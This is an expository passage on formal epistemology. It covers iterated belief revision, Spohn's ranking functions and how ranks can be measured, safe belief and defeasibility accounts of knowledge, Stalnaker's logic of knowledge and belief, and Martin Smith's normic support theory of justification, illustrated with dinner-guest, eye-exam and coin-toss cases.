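1. The order among the A-worlds stays the same.
2. The order among the other worlds stays the same.
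3. If an A-world was strictly more plausible than some other world, it remains so.
4. If an A-world was at least as plausible as some other world, it remains so.

Each condition corresponds to a postulate about beliefs. The first, for example, requires that more specific information override less specific information. If Sophia learns that her friend drank wine and then that it was red wine, she should end up with the same beliefs as if she had learned only that it was red wine. Darwiche and Pearl proved that revisions satisfy the four postulates exactly when the underlying orderings satisfy the four conditions.

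Spohn's rule also meets these conditions, provided the evidence does not weaken an existing belief in A. So do lexicographic and natural revision, which shows how much the conditions leave open. When Ruth and Naomi hear from Tom's colleague, forgetting is more plausible than kidnapping, but only kidnapping fits what the colleague says. None of the four conditions applies to such a pair, so after the call kidnapping may be more plausible than forgetting, less plausible or equally plausible. Their order then determines what the women believe once they learn that the roads are clear.

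One could fill the gap without numbers by including a comparison in the evidence. Hans Rott has studied such rules, in which a person learns that one proposition is now at least as firmly entrenched as another. After the phone call, Ruth might be more certain that Tom has remembered than that nobody has kidnapped him, while Naomi might be more certain that nobody has kidnapped him. These comparisons are enough to explain why they later disagree. But this approach takes each woman's comparison as given, whereas with ranks it follows from her earlier state and the firmness of the report. Huber adds that the comparison still leaves several ways to revise, since a person can satisfy it by raising the entrenchment of one proposition or lowering that of the other.

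### Where the numbers come from

People can usually say which of two beliefs they would rather give up, but hardly anyone could say that kidnapping has rank 5 rather than 4. Spohn (2007), in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction*, accepts that anyone who uses such numbers in a theory needs to explain what they mean. Economists faced a similar demand about numerical utilities, which became respectable only after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive them from preferences.

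In *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction*, Hild and Spohn (2008) derive ranks from how a person gives up beliefs. Giving up a belief without adopting its negation, which AGM theorists call contraction, is the update with firmness 0. Contraction requires no further number, so one can describe a series of contractions and its result using only what the person believes.

A single contraction shows which of two propositions a person disbelieves more. If Ruth gives up her belief that Tom has neither forgotten nor been kidnapped, she stops disbelieving whichever of the two had the lower rank. A series of contractions can also compare differences in rank. If someone disbelieves four mutually exclusive explanations, A, B, C and D, an observer who can't see the ranks can use such a series to find out whether A is further from B than C is from D.

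| Belief the person gives up | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Neither A nor B is true | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Neither C nor D is true | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Neither A nor C is true | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each contraction lowers the two explanations it concerns by the same amount, until the lower one reaches 0. At the end the person still disbelieves C but no longer disbelieves A, so the observer can infer, without knowing any of the numbers, that the distance from D to C was greater than the distance from B to A. The general test includes a fourth contraction, of the belief that neither B nor D is true, for cases where B or D has the higher rank in its pair.

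With enough comparisons of this kind, one can recover the whole ranking function except for the choice of unit, as with length in metres or feet. Ranks of 0, 1 and 2 represent the same state as 0, 2 and 4, but not 0, 1 and 5. The proof requires many propositions, including several mutually exclusive ones at each finite rank, so it does not apply to an example with three worlds. It also assumes that the person's contractions obey certain laws, one of which is that the order in which the person gives up disbelief in two incompatible propositions makes no difference. Spohn finds these laws convincing, but admits that ranking theory has shaped his intuitions about them.

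Huber (2006), in *The Consistency Argument for Ranking Functions*, measures ranks by counting sources. He imagines disbelieving that Sacramento is the capital of California while passers-by tell him that it is. His rank for the proposition is the number of people who must tell him this before he stops disbelieving it. The sources must be independent and minimally reliable, which real passers-by rarely are. Huber compares this method with using bets to measure degrees of belief, which is also imperfect.

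Huber then argues that a person's numbers should obey the laws of ranking functions. Suppose it takes four sources to end someone's disbelief in A, five for B, but only two for "A or B". The last number is too low, since the law for disjunctions requires four. After three people have said "A or B", the person no longer disbelieves the disjunction but still disbelieves A and still disbelieves B. They believe not-A and believe not-B without believing the two together, so their beliefs are not closed under logical consequence. If the number for "A or B" were too high, say six, four people saying "A" would end the disbelief in A but not in "A or B". The person would then believe that neither is true without believing that A is false. Huber proves that a person's present and possible future beliefs are all consistent and closed exactly when the numbers form a ranking function, and he extends the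 argument to the update rules.

The argument gives people who reject closure, such as a Lockean impressed by the preface paradox, no reason to accept it. Huber presents the argument as advice for people who want only true beliefs, and as many of them as possible. It also relies on assumptions about how reports combine. In the example, three reports of "A or B" must not lower the number for A by more than three, and someone who doubts that testimony adds up this way can resist the proof. Raidl and Spohn show that accuracy considerations can also support ranking theory, but they do not think we can decide how to represent degrees of belief by accuracy alone.

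These results answer the complaint that ranks are meaningless, at least for an idealized person. They do not explain why someone should give kidnapping rank 5 instead of rank 2, or accept a colleague's word with firmness 3. Spohn holds that rationality governs how the rest of a person's beliefs adjust when experience changes some of them, not how experience brings about that initial change. He modelled his rule on Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence in probability theory, which has the same limit. So does a bare ordering, since the AGM postulates do not determine which ordering a person should have.

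### Does anyone need to revise twice?

Goodman and Salow consider repeated revision a pseudo-problem, because people can learn only truths. The actual world therefore belongs to every proposition a person learns, so these propositions can never contradict one another. Learning A and then C leaves open the same worlds as learning "A and C" at once. The person can keep one ordering throughout and always believe what is true in the most plausible worlds that remain.

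On this view, Ruth and Naomi learned from the phone call only that Tom's colleague said he had remembered the dinner. Tom may still have forgotten it, so worlds should also settle whether the colleague would say this. The three possibilities that matter after the call are traffic with a true report, kidnapping with a true report, and forgetting with a false report. Ruth found the false report less plausible than the kidnapping, and Naomi found it more plausible. Their orderings already differed before the call, but the example described the worlds too coarsely to show this. With a finer description, the ordering alone explains why they come to opposite beliefs.

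Ranking theorists can accept the finer description and still find a use for numbers. Suppose a report that Tom remembered has rank 2 if he has forgotten, and rank 0 if he is in traffic or someone has kidnapped him. Forgetting with a false report then has rank 1 + 2 = 3, while kidnapping with a true report has rank 2 for Ruth and 5 for Naomi. The update with firmness 3 produced these same ranks. Adding ranks explains how views about what may have happened to Tom and about the colleague's reliability combine into a single ordering. Without addition, we have to take the ordering of the finer worlds as given.

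A further reply is that people do accept falsehoods and build on them. Ruth may believe the guest that the roads are clear, forget who told her, and later have to give up the belief. Goodman and Salow can describe her as having a false inductive belief based on true evidence, but this requires some truth that she learned and that her ordering already took into account. Huber, following Jeffrey, doubts that experience usually supplies such a truth. A glimpse of a scarf by candlelight may make someone more inclined to think it green than blue without teaching them any proposition that sums up what they saw. If so, they need a rule for evidence that comes in degrees, even if everything they strictly learn is true.

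## Knowledge as belief that true information cannot overturn

Gettier's cases led many philosophers to look for a further requirement for knowledge beyond justified true belief. Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson in 1969, and Peter Klein in 1971, proposed that the belief must also be undefeated, meaning that no further truth would overturn it. This view is called the defeasibility theory of knowledge. A plausibility ordering determines what a person would believe on learning any given truth, so logicians can use it to state the theory as an exact definition. The computer scientists Philippe Lamarre and Yoav Shoham developed a logic of this kind in 1994. Baltag and Smets gave the idea its now standard form in 2008, which van Benthem and Smets (2015) explain in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*.

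### Three standards on one ordering

A plausibility model gives each person a set of open worlds, which are those their information does not exclude, and a total ordering of that set, again with a most plausible member in every non-empty subset. If w is the actual world, a person can stand in three relations to a proposition p:

- They *know p in the strict sense* if p is true in every open world, however implausible.
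- They *safely believe p* if p is true in every open world at least as plausible as w.
- They *plainly believe p* if p is true in all the most plausible open worlds.

Strict knowledge implies safe belief, and safe belief implies plain belief. Safe beliefs are always true, since w is at least as plausible as itself. Strict knowledge covers only what a person's evidence entails, so it excludes inductive knowledge, which safe belief allows. Bonanno, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, in *Logic and the Foundations of Game and Decision Theory (LOFT 7)*, describe safe belief as a weak notion of defeasible knowledge.

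Safe beliefs are exactly the beliefs that survive learning any truth. Suppose p is safe and the person learns a truth A. The actual world w remains open, so the most plausible A-worlds are at least as plausible as w, and p is true in all of them. Now suppose p is not safe. Then p is false in some open world v that is at least as plausible as w. If the person learns only the truth that the actual world is w or v, v will be among the most plausible worlds left, and the person will not believe p. The argument assumes, as before, that p is about facts that learning does not alter.

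Suppose Ruth considers only three worlds and ranks traffic first, forgetting second and kidnapping last. She believes that Tom has remembered the dinner, because he has remembered it in the traffic world.

| If the actual world is | Has Tom remembered? | Ruth's belief that he has is |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Yes | True and safe |
| Forgetting | No | False |
| Kidnapping | Yes | True but not safe |

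If someone has kidnapped Tom, Ruth's belief is true, but the world in which he forgot is more plausible than the actual one. If she learned, correctly, that the roads were clear, she would conclude that he had forgotten. Defining knowledge as reasonable true belief gave the wrong answer in this case. Defining it as safe belief gives the right answer, because safe belief does not rule out the world in which he forgot.

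If Tom is in traffic, Ruth's belief is safe, because no other world is as plausible as the actual one. She does not know in the strict sense that her belief is safe, because her evidence leaves open the kidnapping world, where it is not safe. But she does safely believe that it is safe. If p is true in every world at least as plausible as w, then belief in p is also safe in each of those worlds, because the ordering is transitive. Safe belief therefore satisfies the KK principle, which many philosophers dispute.

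People can also be wrong about which of their beliefs are safe. In the kidnapping world, Ruth believes that her belief about the dinner is safe, as it would be if Tom were in traffic. No such mistake is possible with strict knowledge, because anyone who lacks it strictly knows that they lack it. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, in *The Topology of Belief, Belief Revision and Defeasible Knowledge*, regard this as a serious defect in an account of knowledge, because people often think they know things that they do not.

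### Eliminating and promoting worlds

Baltag and Smets distinguish hard information, which a person treats as beyond doubt, from soft information, which the person accepts but might later give up. Hard information eliminates every world where it is false, while soft information only reorders the worlds. A radical upgrade, also called lexicographic revision, moves all the worlds where the information is true above all the worlds where it is false. A conservative upgrade, also called natural revision, moves only the most plausible worlds where the information is true to the top.

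| Update | Ruth's ordering afterwards, most plausible world first |
|---|---|
| None yet | Traffic, forgetting, kidnapping |
| Hard update | Forgetting, kidnapping |
| Radical upgrade | Forgetting, kidnapping, traffic |
| Conservative upgrade | Forgetting, traffic, kidnapping |

After the hard update or either upgrade, Ruth believes that Tom has forgotten. As before, the two upgrades would lead her to different conclusions if she then learned that he had not. The hard update would lead her to the same conclusion as the radical upgrade, but only the radical upgrade lets her return to the traffic world if the report about the roads turns out to be false.

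Eliminating worlds causes a problem for conditional belief. After the hard update, there are no open worlds where Tom is in traffic, so under the standard definition, Ruth believes everything conditional on his being in traffic. *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (2025) therefore adds selection functions to plausibility models. These functions pick out worlds to consider even when a person knows that the condition is false.

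The updates can also remove knowledge. Suppose that Tom is in traffic and the guest is mistaken about the roads. A hard update would eliminate the actual world, so it is not available. But either upgrade replaces Ruth's safe belief that Tom is in traffic with a false belief that he has forgotten. This doesn't contradict the definition, which requires only that true information not overturn a safe belief.

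But it is true that the guest *said* the roads were clear. Suppose worlds also settle what the guest will say, and Ruth finds it more plausible that Tom has forgotten and the guest is right than that Tom is in traffic and the guest is wrong. If the guest is about to make the mistake, a world where Tom has forgotten is more plausible to her than the actual one, so her belief that he is in traffic is unsafe even before the guest speaks. Many people will find this requirement for knowledge too strict, since it implies that Ruth doesn't know where Tom is because a stranger is about to say something false.

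One response is to drop the requirement that no true information can overturn knowledge. *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* (2025) counts a person as knowing p if they have a true piece of evidence that entails p and that none of their other evidence contradicts. Ruth could then know that Tom was in traffic and lose this knowledge when she heard the guest. Knowledge in this sense still requires more than true justified belief, since the evidence must be true.

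Baltag and Smets also have a general rule that covers many other updates. They describe an event by the signals a person might be receiving, the condition under which each signal can occur, and an ordering of the signals by plausibility. After the event, each possibility consists of a world and a signal that can occur in it. The person ranks these possibilities by the plausibility of their signals and uses the old ordering of worlds to break ties. A radical upgrade, for example, uses one signal that occurs only if the roads are clear and a less plausible one that occurs only if they are not. The rule can also represent secrets. If Bob peeks at a coin without Alice noticing, Alice considers it most plausible that nothing happened.

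Yet the rule cannot handle a remark that something might be true. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang 2026) gives an example in which Alice believes that she locked her office, Bob tells her that it might be open, and she suspends judgment. The paper shows that no event of the kind Baltag and Smets describe can produce this change without giving her new beliefs about the facts. Ruth's case shows the obstacle. If someone tells her that Tom might have forgotten, she should treat traffic and forgetting as equally plausible. But the rule makes two possibilities equally plausible only if their signals are equally plausible and their worlds already were, so it can keep or reverse an old preference between worlds but cannot turn it into a tie.

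This is a limit of the update rule, not of orderings. Spohn's update with firmness 0 would make the required change by giving the forgetting world rank 0, the same rank as the traffic world. Belardinelli and Zhang instead drop the ordering and define an operation that adds worlds directly to the belief set. It violates many of the AGM postulates for giving up beliefs, partly because an announcement can change which sentences about people's beliefs are true.

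### Stalnaker's logic of knowledge and belief

Safe belief starts from an ordering and defines both belief and knowledge. One can also start with knowledge and define belief from it, as Robert Stalnaker does in a 2006 paper, reprinted as Stalnaker (2016), *On logics of knowledge and belief*. His logic rests on these principles:

- Knowledge is closed under logical consequence, implies truth and satisfies the KK principle.
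- Nobody believes both p and not-p.
- People know what they believe and what they do not believe.
- Whoever knows p believes p.
- Whoever believes p believes that they know p.

The last principle fits only a strong kind of belief, not the everyday belief of someone betting on a horse. Stalnaker has in mind subjective certainty, which a person cannot tell apart from knowledge.

These principles imply that you believe p if and only if you do not know that you do not know p. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* gives the proof. Suppose you believe p. Then you believe that you know p, so you do not believe that you don't know it. Since knowledge implies belief, you do not know that you don't know it. Conversely, suppose you do not believe p. Then you know that you don't believe it. You also know that knowing p would require believing it, so you know that you do not know p.

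Ruth's model fits this equivalence if knowledge is safe belief. If someone has kidnapped Tom, she does not know that he remembered the dinner. But the traffic world is more plausible than the actual one, and in the traffic world she does know it. So she does not know that she lacks this knowledge, and she believes that he remembered.

Knowledge in Stalnaker's system obeys the modal logic S4.2, which adds one principle to closure, truth and the KK principle: if you don't know that you don't know p, then you know that you don't know not-p. Given the definition of belief, this is equivalent to requiring that no one believes both p and not-p. Belief obeys KD45, so beliefs are consistent, closed under logical consequence and open to introspection, but can be false.

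The system cannot also include negative introspection for knowledge, the principle that anyone who does not know p knows that they do not know it. If it did, anyone who did not know that they lacked knowledge of p would know p. Belief would then be the same as knowledge, and nobody could believe anything false.

In Stalnaker's logic, anyone who believes something without knowing it also believes that they know it. *A General Theory of Propositional Modal Bundled Modalities* (2026) notes that, in models of S4.2, believing without knowing is equivalent to what logicians have called "Dunning-Kruger ignorance", or not knowing something but believing that one does. This consequence is acceptable if belief means subjective certainty, but not for belief in general, since a cautious historian may believe a claim and admit that they do not know it.

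*Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017) questions whether all of Stalnaker's principles concern the same kind of knowledge. It argues that they seem plausible only because readers shift between what a person knows from the evidence they have and what they could come to know by gathering more. The paper separates these two notions and defines belief using both.

*Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* proves that giving up the KK principle leaves the logic of belief unchanged if one keeps Stalnaker's other principles. But if one gives up KK and keeps only his definition of belief, as not knowing that one does not know, and the special principle of S4.2, a person may believe p and believe q without believing their conjunction. For all they know, they know p, and for all they know, they know q, but they know that they do not know the conjunction.

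### Total orderings and Stalnaker's objection

Safe belief on a total ordering obeys S4.3, a stronger logic than S4.2. For any p and q, the person either knows that if they know p then q is true, or knows that if they know q then p is true. Otherwise there would be two worlds at least as plausible as the actual one, a first where they know p but q is false and a second where they know q but p is false. Since the ordering is total, one of these is at least as plausible as the other. Whatever the person knows in a world is true in every world at least as plausible, so either p would be true in the second world or q would be true in the first, a contradiction.

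It is strange for logic to guarantee this when p is about Tom's car and q is about the weather in Lima. S4.2 is less demanding because it allows any two worlds compatible with what a person knows to be incomparable, provided that some third world is at least as plausible as both. Baltag and colleagues explain that Stalnaker argued against the defeasibility theory because he defends S4.2 and rejects the stronger logic. On a total ordering, one error can also prevent a person from knowing unrelated things.

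Baltag and colleagues reply that the defeasibility theory does not need a total ordering. Working with topological models, which include orderings as a special case, they keep Stalnaker's definition of belief and apply it again after each update. They prove that a person knows p if and only if they would still believe p after learning any truth. To see why, suppose that a person does not know p and learns that they do not know it. This removes every world where they know p. For each world that remains, there is a world at least as plausible where p is false, and that world remains too. So they do not know p in any remaining world, and they stop believing it. In Ruth's case, the proposition that she does not know that Tom remembered is true in exactly the forgetting and kidnapping worlds, so it is the same proposition as the one that the roads are clear, which overturned her belief before.

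Adding a fourth world shows a drawback of this result. Suppose Ruth again considers a breakdown, and cannot say whether it is more or less plausible than forgetting, or equally plausible. Both are less plausible than traffic and more plausible than kidnapping. Someone has in fact kidnapped Tom, and Ruth learns that the roads are clear. In the forgetting world she would now know that Tom had forgotten, and in the breakdown world she would know that he had not. Both worlds are more plausible than the actual one, so by Stalnaker's definition she believes that he has forgotten and also believes that he has not.

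Defining belief as truth in all the most plausible worlds avoids this contradiction, since Ruth would believe only that one of the two had happened. But when some worlds are incomparable, a safe belief under this definition need not survive every truth. If Tom's car has broken down, he remembered the dinner in every world at least as plausible as the actual one, so Ruth safely believes that he remembered. When she learns that the roads are clear, a world where he forgot becomes one of the most plausible left, and she loses the belief.

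### Plausibility measures

Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I* generalizes orderings in another direction, assigning a plausibility to each proposition instead of ordering single worlds. The values need not be numbers, and two of them may be incomparable. The main requirement is that a proposition be at least as plausible as any proposition that entails it. Probabilities meet this condition, and so do Spohn's ranks, with lower ranks counting as more plausible. Partial orderings of worlds can also be translated into plausibility assignments of this kind.

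On their account, a person believes p if they know that p is more plausible than not-p. This is equivalent to p being true in the most plausible worlds when plausibility is given by a single ranking function, but not when it is given by probabilities. In a fair lottery with three tickets, each ticket is more likely to lose than to win, so the lottery paradox returns. The framework can thus describe theories of belief with and without closure, but choosing between them requires a further argument. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) applies the same generality to groups by extending common p-belief from probabilities to plausibility measures. Economists had defined common p-belief to describe what people believe, to at least a given degree, about one another's beliefs.

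Friedman and Halpern also let a person be unsure which plausibility measure is correct. For example, Alice may not know whether it typically rains in San Francisco in the summer, so a dry day is more plausible than a wet one in some of the worlds she considers possible but not in others. An ordinary plausibility model cannot represent this, because it gives Alice the same ordering in every open world, so she always knows what she finds plausible. For the same reason, it cannot represent people who are wrong about their own beliefs. Belardinelli and Zhang give the example of an employer who professes to believe in gender equality but consistently favours one gender in hiring. Van Benthem and Smets point out that letting the ordering vary from world to world allows for such cases, but that people then no longer automatically know what they believe.

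### Whose plausibility?

None of these definitions restricts which worlds a person may find plausible. Suppose that Vera, who is also waiting for Tom, finds kidnapping the most plausible explanation whenever a friend is late. She has no evidence for this, but today someone has kidnapped Tom. The actual world is more plausible to her than any other, so she would keep her belief whatever truth she learned. Her belief is therefore safe, and the definition counts it as knowledge. Ruth's ordering is far more sensible, but she does not believe that anyone has kidnapped Tom.

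Lehrer, Paxson and Klein could deny that Vera has knowledge, because they required an undefeated belief to be justified as well. Plausibility models have no separate condition of justification, so any requirement of justification has to be built into the ordering. Friedman and Halpern treat plausibility as a person's own estimate, which is the right choice for predicting how Vera will change her mind. But whether she has knowledge also depends on whether it is reasonable for her to find kidnapping plausible.

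The ordering could instead describe how things normally go, whatever anyone thinks. In *Defeasible Modalities*, Britz and Varzinczak (2013) use such an ordering to represent, for example, that flipping a switch normally turns on the light, even though the bulb may have blown. They stress that their ordering does not define anyone's knowledge or beliefs. If Vera expected a kidnapping, that would not make kidnapping normal in this sense. A theory of knowledge built on such an ordering would still have to explain what makes one world more normal than another, and why people should believe that things are normal.

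## Normality as the absence of anything needing explanation

The philosopher Martin Smith proposes that a situation is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. He uses this idea to explain why people should believe that things are normal. People who believe only that things are normal can still be wrong, but whenever they are, something has interfered that explains the mistake. Smith's theory concerns which beliefs a person's evidence justifies, and justification is only part of what knowledge requires.

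### Normic support

*What Else Justification Could Be* (Smith 2010) adapts a case from Dana Nelkin. A computer picks its background colour at random each time it starts, with a 999,999 in a million chance of blue and a one in a million chance of red. Its owner switches it on and leaves the room before the screen lights up. Bruce, who knows nothing about the random choice, walks in, sees a blue screen and believes that it is blue. He could be hallucinating, or a coloured light could be shining on the screen, and the chance of an error of this kind is presumably greater than one in a million. Yet Bruce can simply say that the screen is blue, while the owner should say only that it almost certainly is.

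Smith explains the difference by asking what would follow if each were wrong. If the screen looks blue to Bruce but is not, there must be some explanation. If the computer happened to select red, there need not be one, because red was one of a million possible results and none needs more explanation than the others.

A person's evidence *normically supports* p if and only if p is true in all the most normal worlds that the evidence leaves open. When evidence normically supports p, p could be false only if things were less normal than the evidence requires. This definition applies the simplest rule for belief to an ordering based on the need for explanation. In 2010 Smith proposed that normic support is necessary for justification and left open whether it is sufficient.

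Smith gives a legal example in *Between Probability and Certainty* (2016). A hundred people, including Joe, attend a concert for which the organisers sold only one ticket. Joe is 99% likely to be a gatecrasher, but few people would punish him on that basis. Most would accept the word of an eyewitness who saw him climb the fence, even if her testimony made his guilt somewhat less than 99% probable. If the witness is wrong, she must have lied or made a mistake, whereas Joe could be the one person with a ticket without anything abnormal having happened. Smith argues in *Justification, Normalcy and Evidential Probability* that raising the probability threshold for belief would not rule out the unjustified statistical belief while allowing the justified one, because the statistical belief is more probable.

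The theory also explains why Ruth may believe that nobody has kidnapped Tom but not that her lottery ticket will lose, because a kidnapping would need a special explanation and a winning ticket would not. The order of her other worlds is less clear. Heavy traffic, a breakdown and a lapse of memory could each explain why Tom is late, and it isn't obvious which of them most needs an explanation itself. Smith does not try to give a full account of explanation.

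### Fifty dinner guests

Normic support is closed under conjunction, for the same reason that belief is on Hintikka's account. Smith measures how strongly the evidence supports a proposition by how abnormal things would have to be, given that evidence, for the proposition to be false. For "p and q" to be false, only one of the two has to be false, so the conjunction has exactly as much support as its less supported conjunct. Spohn's ranks behave in the same way.

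Suppose fifty people have accepted a dinner invitation and each is 90% likely to come. The host's evidence normically supports the proposition that all fifty will come, since any absence would have an explanation, such as an illness or an accident. But if the guests' chances are independent, the probability that they all come is only about one in 200.

Smith considers two responses. One is to require a minimum probability as well as normic support, which means giving up closure for justification. The other is to accept that people can be justified in believing something very improbable. He thinks the second is worth exploring, because it would be strange to agree, one guest at a time, that each will come and then refuse to agree that everyone will. A host worried about accidents would probably also hesitate to say outright that any particular guest will come.

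Still, this host is almost certain to be wrong about the party. Normic support guarantees that the mistake will have an explanation, but it does not make mistakes rare. Someone who mainly wants true beliefs has little reason to prefer this guarantee to a high probability of being right.

### What "normal" could mean

In Smith's sense, what is normal can be statistically unusual. Suppose roadworks delay a commuter day after day, but without them the commuter would always be home by six. The commuter would still *normally* be home by six, because something interferes whenever they are late. A statistical reading would make late arrivals normal. It would also make it normal for any given lottery ticket to lose, which Smith wants to avoid.

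A functional reading counts things as normal when they do what they evolved or were designed to do. This too differs from statistical normality, since the function of a sperm cell is to fertilise an egg and hardly any do. The reading matches Smith's account of lotteries, because the machine works as designed whichever ticket it picks. But it does not extend easily to things without a function. A landslide across a quiet road would need explaining, although no part of the hillside has malfunctioned.

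One can also treat normality as a theoretical term, as Goodman and Salow mostly do, and judge an ordering by the theory of knowledge it yields. Lewis treated similarity this way in his theory of counterfactuals. An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on how people ordinarily use the word "normal". Annina Loets, in *Choice Points for a Theory of Normality* (2022), argues that English constructions with "normal" are a poor guide to the kinds of normality that matter for knowledge. If so, the commuter example shows that Smith's sense of the word exists but not that justification depends on it. The theoretical approach, however, gives no independent reason to rank worlds one way rather than another.

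A theory must also specify whether what is normal varies from world to world. In one sense it clearly does, since whether it is normal for Anna to be up after midnight depends on her habits. Goodman and Salow reply that a single ordering can allow for this, because Anna's habits are part of each world being ordered. Among worlds where she usually goes to bed late, one where she does so tonight is more normal than one where she goes to bed early, whichever world is actual.

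Whether all worlds share one ordering matters for the KK principle. Safe belief satisfies KK because the ordering is transitive. If each world had its own ordering, a person might be able to disregard some possibility under the actual world's ordering but not under the ordering of another world they could not rule out. They could then know something without knowing that they knew it. Loets is among the critics of attempts to defend KK by appeal to normality.

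Loets also raises the problem that large errors are less abnormal on an unreliable scale than on a good one. If Bjorn's scale might be unreliable, worlds where it is badly wrong may be fairly normal, so he would learn little about his weight. Goodman and Salow answer that people usually know, from testimony or experience, that their scales are not too unreliable. That knowledge is also inductive, so their answer requires an ordering on which having a very unreliable scale is itself abnormal.

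### One mistake in an eye exam

Littlejohn and Dutant (2020) object in *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality* that people can be justified in holding inconsistent beliefs, which Smith's theory rules out. In their main example, you take an eye exam, see a long series of clear letters and remember them all. The doctor then tells you that you made only one mistake. Your belief about each letter seems justified, and so does your belief in the doctor's report, but these beliefs can't all be true.

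Smith's answer to the preface paradox does not help here. He holds that authors have only statistical evidence that their books contain a mistake, so they are not justified in believing it. But the doctor's report is testimony, which would need explaining if it were false. Either you misread a letter or the doctor is wrong, so something abnormal has happened.

Smith could say that misreading one particular letter would have been more normal than any other error. You would then lose your justification only for that belief, but you couldn't tell which one it was. Littlejohn and Dutant consider this too externalist, meaning that it makes justification depend too much on facts hidden from you.

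If misreading any one letter would have been just as normal as misreading any other, you lose your justification for all your beliefs about particular letters and may believe only that all but one of your answers were right. Littlejohn and Dutant find this too sceptical. They imagine a judge who learns, after years of trials, that exactly one of the people convicted was innocent. If punishment requires a justified belief in guilt, the judge would have to release everyone convicted.

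Smith could instead use different evidence, or a different ordering, for each proposition. All of your beliefs could then be justified, including your belief in the report, but closure would fail. You could even be justified in believing "p and q" without being justified in believing p.

This dilemma arises for any theory on which a person should believe exactly what is true in all the most normal worlds, whether or not it uses Smith's account of normality, because such beliefs are always consistent. Suspending judgement about every letter would be reasonable with three letters but hard to accept with a thousand.

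Littlejohn and Dutant's second objection concerns sentences like "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do." Such a sentence could be true, but it seems nobody could be justified in believing it. Suppose your evidence normally supports p but does not support the claim that you know p. By rational monotonicity, you can then add the claim that you do not know p to your evidence without losing the support for p. The enlarged evidence supports both p and your not knowing p, so by closure it supports the conjunction.

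Smith could block the argument by holding that evidence for p always supports the claim that you know p. Littlejohn and Dutant think this is too strong. Suppose you glance at an unmarked clock and learn roughly where the hand is. A world where the hand is in a slightly different place, and so you learn something slightly different, seems no less normal.

They propose making normality a condition on knowledge instead, and defining justification in terms of knowledge. On one version, you are justified in believing p if you are not in a position to know that you are not in a position to know p. After the eye exam, this condition can hold for each letter and for the doctor's report, but never for "p, and I don't know p". A drawback is that justified beliefs need not be consistent or closed under conjunction.

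### Fair coins

Neither result of a fair coin toss needs more explanation than the other. Smith concludes that no sequence of fair tosses, not even one that is all heads, is less normal than any other.

In *Coin trials*, Smith (2018) accepts a principle about belief that fits this view. If you know that a coin is fair, and you are not justified in believing that it won't be flipped, then you are not justified in believing that it won't land tails. Cian Dorr, Jeremy Goodman and John Hawthorne had used this seemingly harmless principle to construct a puzzle. Suppose someone will flip up to 1,000 fair coins in order, stopping at the first heads. You know that the first coin will be flipped, so you are not justified in believing that it won't land tails. If it does land tails, the second coin will be flipped, so you are not justified in believing that the second coin won't be flipped. Repeating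 the argument shows that you are not justified in believing that the last coin won't be flipped, although the chance that it will be is less than one in 10³⁰⁰.

Smith holds that his theory preserves the principle and still leaves people justified in believing much about the future, because we do not regard most future events as the results of a lottery. For example, a sudden fatal heart attack in an apparently healthy person would need a special explanation, while that person's continued health would not. Goodman and Salow reject the principle. They agree that one toss cannot make a sufficient difference to normality, but hold that many small differences can add up to a sufficient one.

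### Heading for Heads

Goodman and Salow test Smith's view with a case they call *Heading for Heads*. A bag holds one fair coin and one double-headed coin. You draw one at random and, without inspecting it, flip it 100 times. It lands heads every time, because it is the double-headed coin. Surely you can now learn this, but three assumptions imply that you can't:

1. Before the tosses, you are not justified in believing that you drew the double-headed coin. So at least one world where you drew the fair coin is at least as normal as the world where you drew the double-headed one.
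2. All sequences of fair tosses are equally normal. So the world where the fair coin lands heads 100 times is also at least as normal as the double-headed world.
3. New evidence removes worlds but does not reorder those that remain. After 100 heads, only these two worlds remain, and the fair-coin world is still at least as normal as the other.

You are therefore not justified in believing the coin is double-headed, even though the probability that it is fair has fallen below one in 10³⁰. More tosses would not help, since the argument applies to any number of them.

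Smith's treatment of a similar case suggests he would accept this conclusion. Suppose Sue enters a fair lottery with 100 tickets every year. People tend to think they can know that she will not win fifty years running. But this is exactly as probable as winning once in a lottery with 10¹⁰⁰ tickets, which they do not think they can rule out. Smith attributes the difference to a bias, citing psychological research suggesting that people are reluctant to accept that chance can produce patterns. According to Goodman and Salow, he also denies that discovering such a run of wins would justify believing that the lottery was rigged. On this view, you can be almost certain that your coin is double-headed, and bet accordingly, but you should not believe it outright.

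The comparison with the larger lottery is convincing if you already know that Sue's lottery is fair, but much less so if you are trying to find out whether it is. A fair coin is as likely to produce 100 heads as any other particular sequence, but a double-headed coin is certain to. Seeing 100 heads therefore gives you a reason to conclude that the coin is double-headed, and this reason does not depend on any bias about patterns.

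Smith could allow for this by giving up the third assumption. All sequences of fair tosses would be equally normal beforehand, but once you had seen 100 heads, the fair-coin world would become less normal than the double-headed one. This would violate the AGM inclusion postulate, because you would gain a belief that did not follow from your old beliefs and your new evidence. Giving up the assumption also fits poorly with Smith's idea of normality, since whether an event needs a special explanation does not seem to depend on who has observed it.

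Goodman and Salow reject the second assumption instead. They rank the fair-coin worlds by how probable their total number of heads is, and treat the double-headed world as exactly as normal as a fair-coin world with 50 heads. At first you can't rule out either coin, but seeing 100 heads lets you rule out the fair one. They admit this model is too simple. After 50 heads in a row, you would still have to take seriously the possibility that the coin is fair and will now land tails 50 times, because a total of 50 heads is perfectly normal. They think deriving the ordering from probability gives better results.

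Their approach has a drawback that Smith's avoids. If you rank the possible sequences of 100 fair coin tosses by their number of heads, you can rule out 100 heads but not a particular jumbled sequence with 50 heads, although the two are equally improbable. Smith's theory does not let you believe of any sequence that it will not occur. In *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*, Smith asks what people can justifiably believe about striking results, such as 100 heads, and says that the puzzle has no obvious solution. A probability threshold would bring back the lottery paradox, with sequences in place of tickets.

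### Noisy instruments

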